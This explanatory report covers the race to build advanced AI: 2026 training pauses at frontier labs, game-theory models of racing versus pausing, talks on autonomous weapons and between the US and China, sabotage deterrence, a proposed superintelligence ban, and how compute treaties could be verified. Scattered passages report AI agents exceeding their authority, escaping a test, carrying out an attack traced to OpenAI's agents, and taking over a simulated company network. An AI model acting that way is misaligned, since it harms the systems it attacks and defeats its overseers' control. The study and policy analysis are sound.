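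Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it may use a new frontier model to build the next one, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors. It also reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models are improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which makes a short wait look less adequate.

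These pauses show that competition leaves some room for restraint, but they are weaker evidence that it leaves enough. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted less than a month in total, and its best Chinese competitors were several months behind. Both pauses followed embarrassing failures, and OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to hold back a model that exceeds its authority, since such a model is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Stronger evidence would be a company giving up first place for safety without having had an accident.

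### Whether restraint would leave the field to others

Defenders of the race worry that if careful developers hold back, careless ones will take over. Amodei accepts part of this argument while asking the industry to slow down. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He would stop only if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

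Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not fully answer this worry, because they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They argue that no rival is certain to do so, and that one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. The disagreement is mainly about how much China's plans depend on America's. The 2026 pauses are weak evidence that one side's restraint encourages the other's, since Anthropic delayed its own training two months after OpenAI's pause and did not visibly rush to exploit it. But the two companies faced the same public pressure, and China's government may respond differently.

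Another answer is that safety researchers need frontier models, both to study and to carry out some of the research. This is a good argument against freezing AI at a low level forever, but a weaker one for hurrying, because a slower pace gives researchers more time with each generation of models. A pause can, however, limit researchers' access to those models. OpenAI's September pause covered internal use of its frontier models as well as training, according to ANI.

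The plan to hand safety research to AI also depends on companies giving that research enough computing power when they could use the power to get ahead. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team that would build an automated alignment researcher. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports, had not kept the promise.

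## What game theory says about racing and pausing

A country deciding whether to hold back in an AI race has to guess what its rival will do, and the rival has to guess too. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. Game theorists give each player a payoff for each outcome, which is a number representing how much that player values it. They then look for stable outcomes, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own choice.

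### Two kinds of race

Suppose two equally capable countries must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause, without knowing what the other has decided. People who think a race is unavoidable usually think of this choice as a prisoner's dilemma. The table shows one country's payoffs, and its rival's are the same.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | 0.06 |
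| **Race** | 0.57 | 0.28 |

Each country does better by racing, whether its rival pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). So both race and get 0.28, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. Promising to pause does not help, because each country would gain by breaking the promise.

In a trust game, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, the best choice depends on the rival.

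| Trust game | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| **Race** | 0.33 | −0.03 |

Each country now prefers to pause if the other does (0.50 against 0.33), but still prefers to race if the other races. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both stable. Neither country gains by breaking a mutual pause, so the main obstacle is the fear that the other will not keep to it.

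The payoffs in both tables follow from a model by Roussel and colleagues, in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The tables differ only in that the countries in the second think a catastrophe would be three times as bad. Katzke and Futerman likewise describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

### How much fear of catastrophe it takes

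*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum essay by a philosophy teacher, gives the simplest version of the calculation. In it, a country that races while its rival pauses will either win or cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe cancels the expected gain from racing. Above 10 per cent, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game. If a catastrophe would be as bad as winning would be good, the threshold is 50 per cent.

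How bad it would be to lose the race affects how sure a country must be that its rival will pause before pausing itself, but it does not affect the threshold, because nobody is losing during a mutual pause.

One reader of the essay objected that the benefit of winning could be as great as the harm from a catastrophe. For example, a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from dying of old age might accept a large risk. Two people who value winning differently can therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe but disagree about which game they are in.

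Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote the condition as a formula. In their model for RAND, two countries develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to get AGI receives A and the second receives B. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra risk. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

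(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a trust game if c is the larger side. Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 75 per cent. The expected gain from accelerating is then a quarter of 8, or 2. If the extra risk costs each country more than 2, both would prefer a mutual slowdown.

In this model, racing is always the best reply to a racing rival, however bad the catastrophe would be. Both countries bear the full loss c as soon as either accelerates, so a country that stays careful alone reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

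Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them gets AGI. Each can then threaten to race in every later round if the other races once. This threat can keep both careful if AGI is probably many rounds away and they do better in the meantime when both are cautious than when both race. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because the game may end before the punishment has done much harm. This partly supports Aschenbrenner, who thought any arms-control agreement would be extremely unstable around the time of superintelligence. It is also a reason to seek an agreement early.

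### When the race has already begun

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the bleaker conclusion that the prospect of a worse disaster does not deter either side from deploying first. Suppose a rival is certain to deploy a dangerous system next month, and that it has a 15 per cent chance of causing a global disaster. If a country deploys an equally dangerous system first, the risk is still 15 per cent, but that country gets the prize if all goes well. The harm from a disaster would be the same either way, so its size does not affect the choice.

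Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which countries deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse. He attributes the difference from the RAND model to timing, because Abraham and colleagues consider countries that can still choose whether to start a race. In both models a country should race if its rival certainly will, but they differ in whether they treat the rival's racing as certain.

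Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, which is hard to reconcile with how quickly AI companies have copied one another so far. He predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are weak evidence against this, because they were short and OpenAI is not a state.

A race can also slow down after it has begun. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model companies that keep choosing their speed while safety research gradually raises the level of capability that is safe. Two equally advanced companies both pause if they are slightly above the safe level, but race if they are far above it. Greater danger, faster safety research and more patience all favour slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

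### Numbers, enmity and information

Many of these models build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

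The larger μ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to a basic case, then changes one thing at a time.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
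|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, and reducing the enmity between them lowers it. More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks with safety to catch up, while one that doesn't know where it stands is less tempted. When every team knows all the capabilities, close races are the dangerous ones, because the leader has to cut safety to stay ahead of a rival just behind. These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody can measure μ or enmity for real countries.

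Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect who wins. They call a race more decisive if a small lead gives a larger chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then greatly improves the chance of winning.

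The effect of information also depends on how decisive the race is. Countries that know each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, or take more risks if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only in very decisive races. In their main example, it becomes riskier once a lead of 0.1 gives more than about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

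Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", but the true numbers were secret. The US Air Force greatly overestimated them, and the United States hurried to build missiles of its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Public knowledge of a close race can also speed it up, as when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and the United States followed four months later. South Africa, by contrast, developed nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. These cases are illustrations of the model, so they are weak evidence that it is right.

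The competition in AI is fairly public, because companies publish test scores and release their models. It is also close, with the best Chinese models only a few months behind. This combination is dangerous if superintelligence would be decisive, but otherwise openness probably helps. Hiding capabilities can also make it harder for companies to keep to a slower pace, as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports for the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

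### When a moratorium would serve both sides

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would each find it in their own interest to pause the development of superintelligence. Their model has five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far one state is ahead. Equal rivals have a gap of 0.
- The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0, where second place is as good as first, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
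- The cost of catastrophe, C, is measured on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 and losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − W.
- Uncertainty, σ, makes the outcome depend less on capability and more on luck.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner avoids catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races.

If winning is worth W = 1, losing safely is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C, then C = 3 means the drop from losing to catastrophe is three times as large as the drop from winning to losing. A leader who would rather die than be ruled by the enemy would set C below zero.

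Racing gives a state a speed boost, B = (1 − s)/σ. With s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, B is 1.5. If an equal rival pauses, racing then raises the state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

The decision also depends on r, the rival's chance of winning if both sides make the same choice. For the leading state, r = 1/(1 + e^(Δ/σ)), and for the state behind it is 1 minus that number. A state prefers to pause if its rival pauses when

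C > W × r × (1 − e^(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

and prefers to pause even if its rival races when

C > s × W × r × (e^B − 1) / (1 − s) − 1

For equal rivals, r is 0.5. If W is 1, the first threshold is 0.5 × 0.777 / 0.15 − 1, or about 1.6, and the second is 0.85 × 0.5 × 3.48 / 0.15 − 1, or about 8.9. So both states race if C is 1, they are in a trust game if C is 3, and each pauses whatever the other does if C is 10. The payoff tables above show the cases where C is 1 and 3.

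The thresholds change a good deal with the other quantities. Each row of the next table differs from the case of equal rivals in one respect.

| Case | C above which a state pauses if its rival does | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| State that leads by 0.2 | Any C | 1.4 |
| State that is 0.2 behind | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
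| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Racing risk of 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Racing risk of 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

If one state leads by 0.2 and C is 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader accepts this because it is still likely to win, and joining the race would add to the danger. Supporters of an American race fear something close to this, that a careful United States would give a reckless China a better chance of winning. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard holds back from a dangerous technology unless it catches up, as long as the rivals are only moderately hostile.

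More uncertainty makes a pause easier because racing adds less to a state's chance of winning. When the uncertainty parameter σ is 0.2, a state that races against an equal, pausing rival has only a 68 per cent chance of winning. In Roussel and colleagues' equations, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides which one, but they describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

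In the last two rows of the table, a higher risk from racing makes a mutual pause easier to sustain but makes pausing alone much harder to justify. This happens because a state that accepts more risk also gains more speed in the model, so a state that pauses alone is more likely to lose.

In a trust game, each state also has to decide whether it trusts the other enough to pause. Given the payoffs for equal rivals in the basic case, a state should pause at C = 2 only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to pause too. The required confidence falls to 48 per cent at C = 3 and 20 per cent at C = 5. So two governments that are very afraid of catastrophe need less trust in each other, and may be able to accept weaker checks that the other is keeping its word.

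### What the moratorium model leaves out

The model has two states that choose once and cannot react to each other. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that adding more states would make a moratorium harder to sustain. They based the 15 per cent risk from racing on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. They also assume that pausing carries no risk.

Giving both states the same view of C is also a simplifying assumption. Suppose one of two equal rivals puts C at 3 and the other puts it at 1. The less worried state will race whatever the other does. The more worried one would have paused with a willing partner, but it now races too, because its C is well below 8.9. One unworried government is therefore enough to start a race, unless the other is worried enough to pause alone.

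Perhaps the biggest problem is that the model's pause is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, safely, and gets the winner's payoff. If nobody built superintelligence, each state would keep its present position, which it might value at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. A state that broke the agreement would have no competitor, so it would be certain to finish first. With a 15 per cent risk, racing alone would be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so the mutual pause would be stable only if C were above about 2.3. If states valued their present position at only 0.25, C would have to be above 4. A country that expected to win the race would therefore be harder to persuade than this model suggests.

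The paper is also a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which is a reason to look carefully at the numbers used in the algebra, though not to doubt the algebra itself, since anyone can check it.

### Where the disagreement lies

These models cannot settle whether a country should race, because the answer depends heavily on what the modeller assumes. For example, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that states value being ahead of their rival more than being safe, and treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. It follows almost automatically from that assumption that states will cut safety. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds to a model for RAND existential and other large risks that build up over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for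 cooperation.

The models are more useful for identifying disagreements. Aschenbrenner roughly agrees with Katzke and Futerman that W is close to 1, because all three think superintelligence would be decisive. They disagree about whether the danger is large enough, and whether governments could trust each other enough, to make a mutual pause stable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring a decisive advantage, which amounts to a lower W. Someone who accepts their view would favour a pause at a lower perceived risk of catastrophe.

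The RAND and Roussel models also differ on whether one country's restraint makes anyone safer while its rival is racing. In the RAND model, Abraham and colleagues assume that the risk is the same whether one side races or both do, so restraint by one side doesn't help. Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner's precautions matter, so a careful state reduces the risk if it wins. Neither assumption is obviously right. A careful country might lose the race and protect nobody, but it might also publish safety research that its rival uses, which neither model includes.

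Even with a reliable estimate of C for a whole country, we would not know how its leaders will choose. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as one rational player, but acknowledge that a party facing an election may put its short-term interests first. A president who would get the credit for winning the race, but leave office before most of the danger arrived, could be in a prisoner's dilemma even if the country as a whole was in a trust game.

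## Ways to limit a race and whether they could hold

Two governments that both fear a catastrophe may still race if neither can tell whether the other has stopped. A limit on the race will therefore hold only if each side can check that the other is keeping it, or if each would keep it even without checks. Proposed limits range from rules for one kind of weapon to a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

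### Rules on autonomous weapons

Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves once activated, for 13 years at the UN in Geneva. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and campaigners want a new one for autonomous weapons. The laws of war apply to these weapons too, so an army that uses one must still distinguish civilians from fighters.

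According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people. Both proposals would probably allow a ship's missile defence, which shoots at objects and behaves predictably.

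Most countries support new rules on autonomous weapons. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on their dangers by 152 votes to 4, with Russia and India voting against. A similar resolution passed a year later by 166 votes to 3. In October 2026, 163 states backed a call in the Assembly's disarmament committee to negotiate an instrument (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). But these votes are not binding, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so a single member can block a new protocol.

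At the convention's review conference in November 2026, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules that about 100 countries supported. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other states had proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Diplomats said some official sessions were cancelled because of Russian objections to the rules of procedure (InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026)).

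The talks ended on 21 November with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Members made some progress by agreeing to write rules rather than only discuss them, but any of the three opponents can still block a binding protocol in 2028.

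Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as some observers and former military officials suggest. Campaigners against landmines did this in 1997, and more than 160 states joined the resulting ban, though the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty without the main military powers can still make a weapon disreputable, but members may abandon it when they feel threatened. Yet Ukraine, which has an obvious use for autonomous drones, was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

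A breach would be hard to prove, because neither a drone's appearance nor its wreckage shows whether a person chose the target. The weapon's records might show this, but the army that launched it would usually hold them.

Even a treaty that every party obeyed would do nothing about cyber-attack, biological weapons or loss of control. It might also not cover the target lists that officers approve in seconds, since a person formally makes the choice.

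### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to talk about the dangers of AI, but so far they have put few limits on the technology. After Xi's visit in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting incidents. It did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*), and it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

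Both governments seem to want to keep the dialogue modest. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said the United States was not "putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open its technology to a rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange ideas on testing and on keeping human judgement in command of AI, but warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times).

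Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If both governments accept this wording, it would go further than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. Even that statement followed months of reported Chinese resistance (GZERO Media, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, 2024).

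The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That could include military decisions, but the statement does not mention military operations and only sets out what the countries should do. The two countries also agreed to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls "strategic stability", a phrase that covers the whole relationship. The White House had not published its own account when RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026) reported on the meeting.

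Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. He told NBC that both leaders thought some limits on AI were a good thing, at least minimal ones. When the interviewer asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

Readers have some reason to be careful with one government's account of what both agreed. In September the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, which is not quite the same as adopting it (羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026)).

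If Bessent's version is the agreement, it forbids very little. Neither government has explained how it would work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). A country could keep the promise by having one general approve an operation and then letting software pick thousands of targets. An outsider could not see whether the general had thought about it, and smaller attacks might not count as "major".

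The incident channel could be more useful, because it might stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, a quick warning from Washington could help China stop them and make retaliation less likely. But Washington would have to know about the accident first. In July, OpenAI took a week after the end of the Hugging Face attack to discover that its own agents were responsible.

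A channel also helps only if both governments answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The new channel will be tested when one of the two governments is embarrassed or angry.

The dialogue does little to reduce any of the three threats. It may make accidents less likely to lead to war. It could also prepare officials for a stricter agreement later, though Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" at the same summit (The Daily Jagran).

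### Slowing down by the companies

Companies could slow the race without waiting for a treaty. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg saw no need for the whole industry to slow down.

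Evaluators inside a company could see much more than outsiders, including unreleased models, records of failed tests and plans for the next training run. Their value would depend on what their contract allowed them to do. OpenAI, for example, limited what METR could examine and publish about the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who could publish a warning without the company's permission would be a stronger check.

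The second step is harder, because the companies would have to agree on what "pace" means. They could set a minimum time between generations of models, which would be easy to check, but a company might make each generation a bigger jump. They could instead limit the computing power used in training, but they would have to let someone inspect their records. American competition law also generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, so the government might have to approve or order a joint slowdown.

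The Trump administration has chosen a weaker arrangement. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. A company can violate the accord without breaking the law, and none of those measures limits how fast it may develop AI. An auditor could still discover that a company was ignoring its own safety rules, which might give its directors or customers a reason to act.

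Critics fear that a slowdown would hand the lead to China. How soon that might happen depends on the size of the lead. If American companies are six months ahead and halve their pace while Chinese companies keep theirs, the Chinese companies would catch up after a year. In September Trump said that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", which would let American companies go at half speed for two or three years before losing first place. The lead he claimed is much longer than the few months that test scores suggest, but anyone who believes him has less reason to fear a slowdown.

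The pauses in 2026 show that AI companies can slow down for weeks. A longer slowdown would have to survive pressure from investors, and one large company that refused to join could make it very expensive for the others. It would not restrain an army that already had the models it wanted, or a hacker with a downloaded model. It could reduce the danger of losing control of AI, provided companies used the extra time for safety research.

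### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think fear of sabotage could restrain governments without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they describe a situation in which any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction.

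A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it saw one dangerously close to superintelligence, it could secretly corrupt the training run or persuade insiders to damage it. If that failed, it could launch open cyber-attacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states already have the means to do much of this, so a basic form of this deterrent already exists. They want governments to make it safer by explaining in advance what would provoke an attack and putting data centres far from cities.

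This plan is attractive because it does not require trust. A government only has to believe that its rival would rather attack than be dominated. Besides deterrence, Hendrycks and colleagues want stricter control of chips and dangerous models to keep them from terrorists. The threat of sabotage alone does nothing about weapons or biological attack, and it makes cyber-attack a normal way of enforcing the rules.

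Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubt that deterrence by sabotage is feasible. A state would have to know how close its rival was to superintelligence and be able to set the project back far enough to matter, and both are difficult. The most important advance might be a better training method, which satellites cannot detect. A developer can also keep copies of a model in several places, so bombing one data centre might delay the rival by only a few months.

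The attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz is a useful comparison. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's centrifuges. This delayed Iran's programme, but Iran replaced the centrifuges within about a year and went on to build many more.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). In the Cold War, a government would have retaliated only if its enemy launched nuclear weapons, which would have been very hard to miss. Under deterrence by sabotage, a government would have to act on an intelligence estimate, before superintelligence existed. If that estimate had a 5 per cent chance each month of wrongly showing that the rival had crossed the line,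 the chance of at least one false alarm over three years would be 84 per cent.

Supporters can answer that a false alarm need not lead to bombing, because a state could begin with a small, deniable act of sabotage. Starting small makes war less likely, but it also weakens the deterrent, since a rival may decide it can survive a few corrupted training runs. The plan works best if sabotage does enough damage to frighten governments without provoking any of them to go to war. Nobody knows whether any form of attack meets both conditions.

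### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed it, as did the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Other signatories included Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

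Such a mixed list shows that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else. It is weaker evidence that they would agree on a treaty, because the statement does not define superintelligence precisely or explain who would enforce the ban. Dean Ball, who helped write the White House's AI Action Plan, asked how anyone could show that superintelligence was safe without building it. He worried that governments would end up building it themselves, as a monopoly.

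Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, answered part of this objection in a draft treaty in November 2025. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, far fewer than today's frontier models need, so it would not have to define superintelligence. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip from 2022. Sixteen H100s, each doing about 400 trillion useful calculations a second, would take almost five years to reach the training limit.

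A limit of this kind is much easier to apply than a comparison with human intelligence. It is also much broader than the statement that Hinton signed, because it would stop companies from training many useful models that are far from superintelligent. A higher limit would block fewer of these models but leave a smaller margin for error.

The American government rejects binding international limits, and neither it nor China's government has proposed a ban. Neither currently seems afraid enough of a catastrophe to think a ban would serve its interests. Amodei also opposes a halt.

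Even a perfect ban would mainly address loss of control. The models that took over a simulated company network in the British tests already exist, and armies could use smaller systems to keep improving drones and targeting software. A ban would help with cyber-attack and biological weapons only by stopping developers from making much more capable models.

### How inspectors could check an agreement

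In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check each other's compliance with rules on large AI projects without revealing their most important secrets. They cannot do so yet because much of the equipment still needs to be developed and tested. Most proposals for such checks rely on frontier AI needing large numbers of specialised chips.

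Inspectors would begin by counting the chips. This is practical because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and those factories depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Each chip could get an identity number at the factory, and its owner would report where it was. Inspectors would then visit data centres and check numbers at random. If an owner had declared 100,000 chips but secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, a random check of 500 would have more than a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

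The count would be less reliable for chips sold before the agreement, smuggled, or made in China's own factories. If the world had 5 million advanced chips and inspectors lost track of just 1 per cent, the missing 50,000 would be enough for a very large training run.

Inspectors would also look for undeclared data centres. A large one uses a lot of power and gives off a lot of heat, so satellites and electricity records can help find it. But a satellite cannot show what the chips are doing, and a government could hide a smaller data centre inside a factory or military base. Interviewing engineers and protecting whistleblowers might reveal some of the sites that these methods miss.

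At a declared site, inspectors would have to find out what the owner was using the chips for. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of the training. Inspectors would choose a short stretch of that record, repeat the calculations and check whether they got the same result. If the developer had lied about the training, the fingerprints would probably not match.

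A developer would not want foreign inspectors to see its data or model, so the two sides could do the repeat calculations in a small data centre that both had examined, with equipment that reports only whether the results match. This would be technically hard to build because each side would suspect the other of hiding something in the hardware.

Devices could also measure the traffic between chips, since chips that train a model together usually exchange far more data than chips that answer customers' questions. This signal is becoming less clear because developers now do much of their training by letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding success, and a model attempting tasks looks similar to one working for customers. A company could also quickly switch a data centre from serving customers to training, so inspectors would have to watch continuously.

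All of these checks weaken as training needs less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. The table applies that rate to a model that now takes 10²⁶ calculations to train, assuming a 90-day run on chips like the H100 and about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment.

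| Time from now | Chips needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 2 years | 4,000 | 5.6 megawatts |
| 4 years | 500 | 700 kilowatts |
| 6 years | About 60 | About 90 kilowatts |

An inspector has a good chance of finding 32,000 chips but very little chance of finding 60 in an ordinary office building. Better chips would further reduce the number needed. The halving time is uncertain (Epoch's range was 5 to 14 months), and progress could slow. The table also describes a fixed level of ability, whereas superintelligence might need far more computing power than any model so far, which would give inspectors longer before a secret project became easy to hide.

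Governments could lower the limit as training got cheaper, but they would then have to inspect more and more small owners, such as universities and ordinary businesses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would also restrict research into better training methods. That might slow the decline in the table, but it would greatly restrict scientific freedom. Compliance would also be much harder to check than a count of chips, because a researcher can work out a new method on paper.

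### What nuclear and biological arms control suggest

Inspection can work well. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it.

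The agreement lasted 32 years, ending in 2019 after the United States had accused Russia of testing and deploying a forbidden missile. Inspection and spying can reveal a breach, but they can't make a government stop, so the other members still have to decide how to respond. Still, while the treaty lasted, it removed a whole class of nuclear weapons from Europe, even though the two sides remained rivals.

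The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible.

Countries later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. Biological weapons are much harder to inspect than missiles because a small laboratory can make either a vaccine or a weapon, often with the same equipment. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft agreement, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats and might expose the secrets of American drug companies. AI companies could make both objections to inspections of their data centres.

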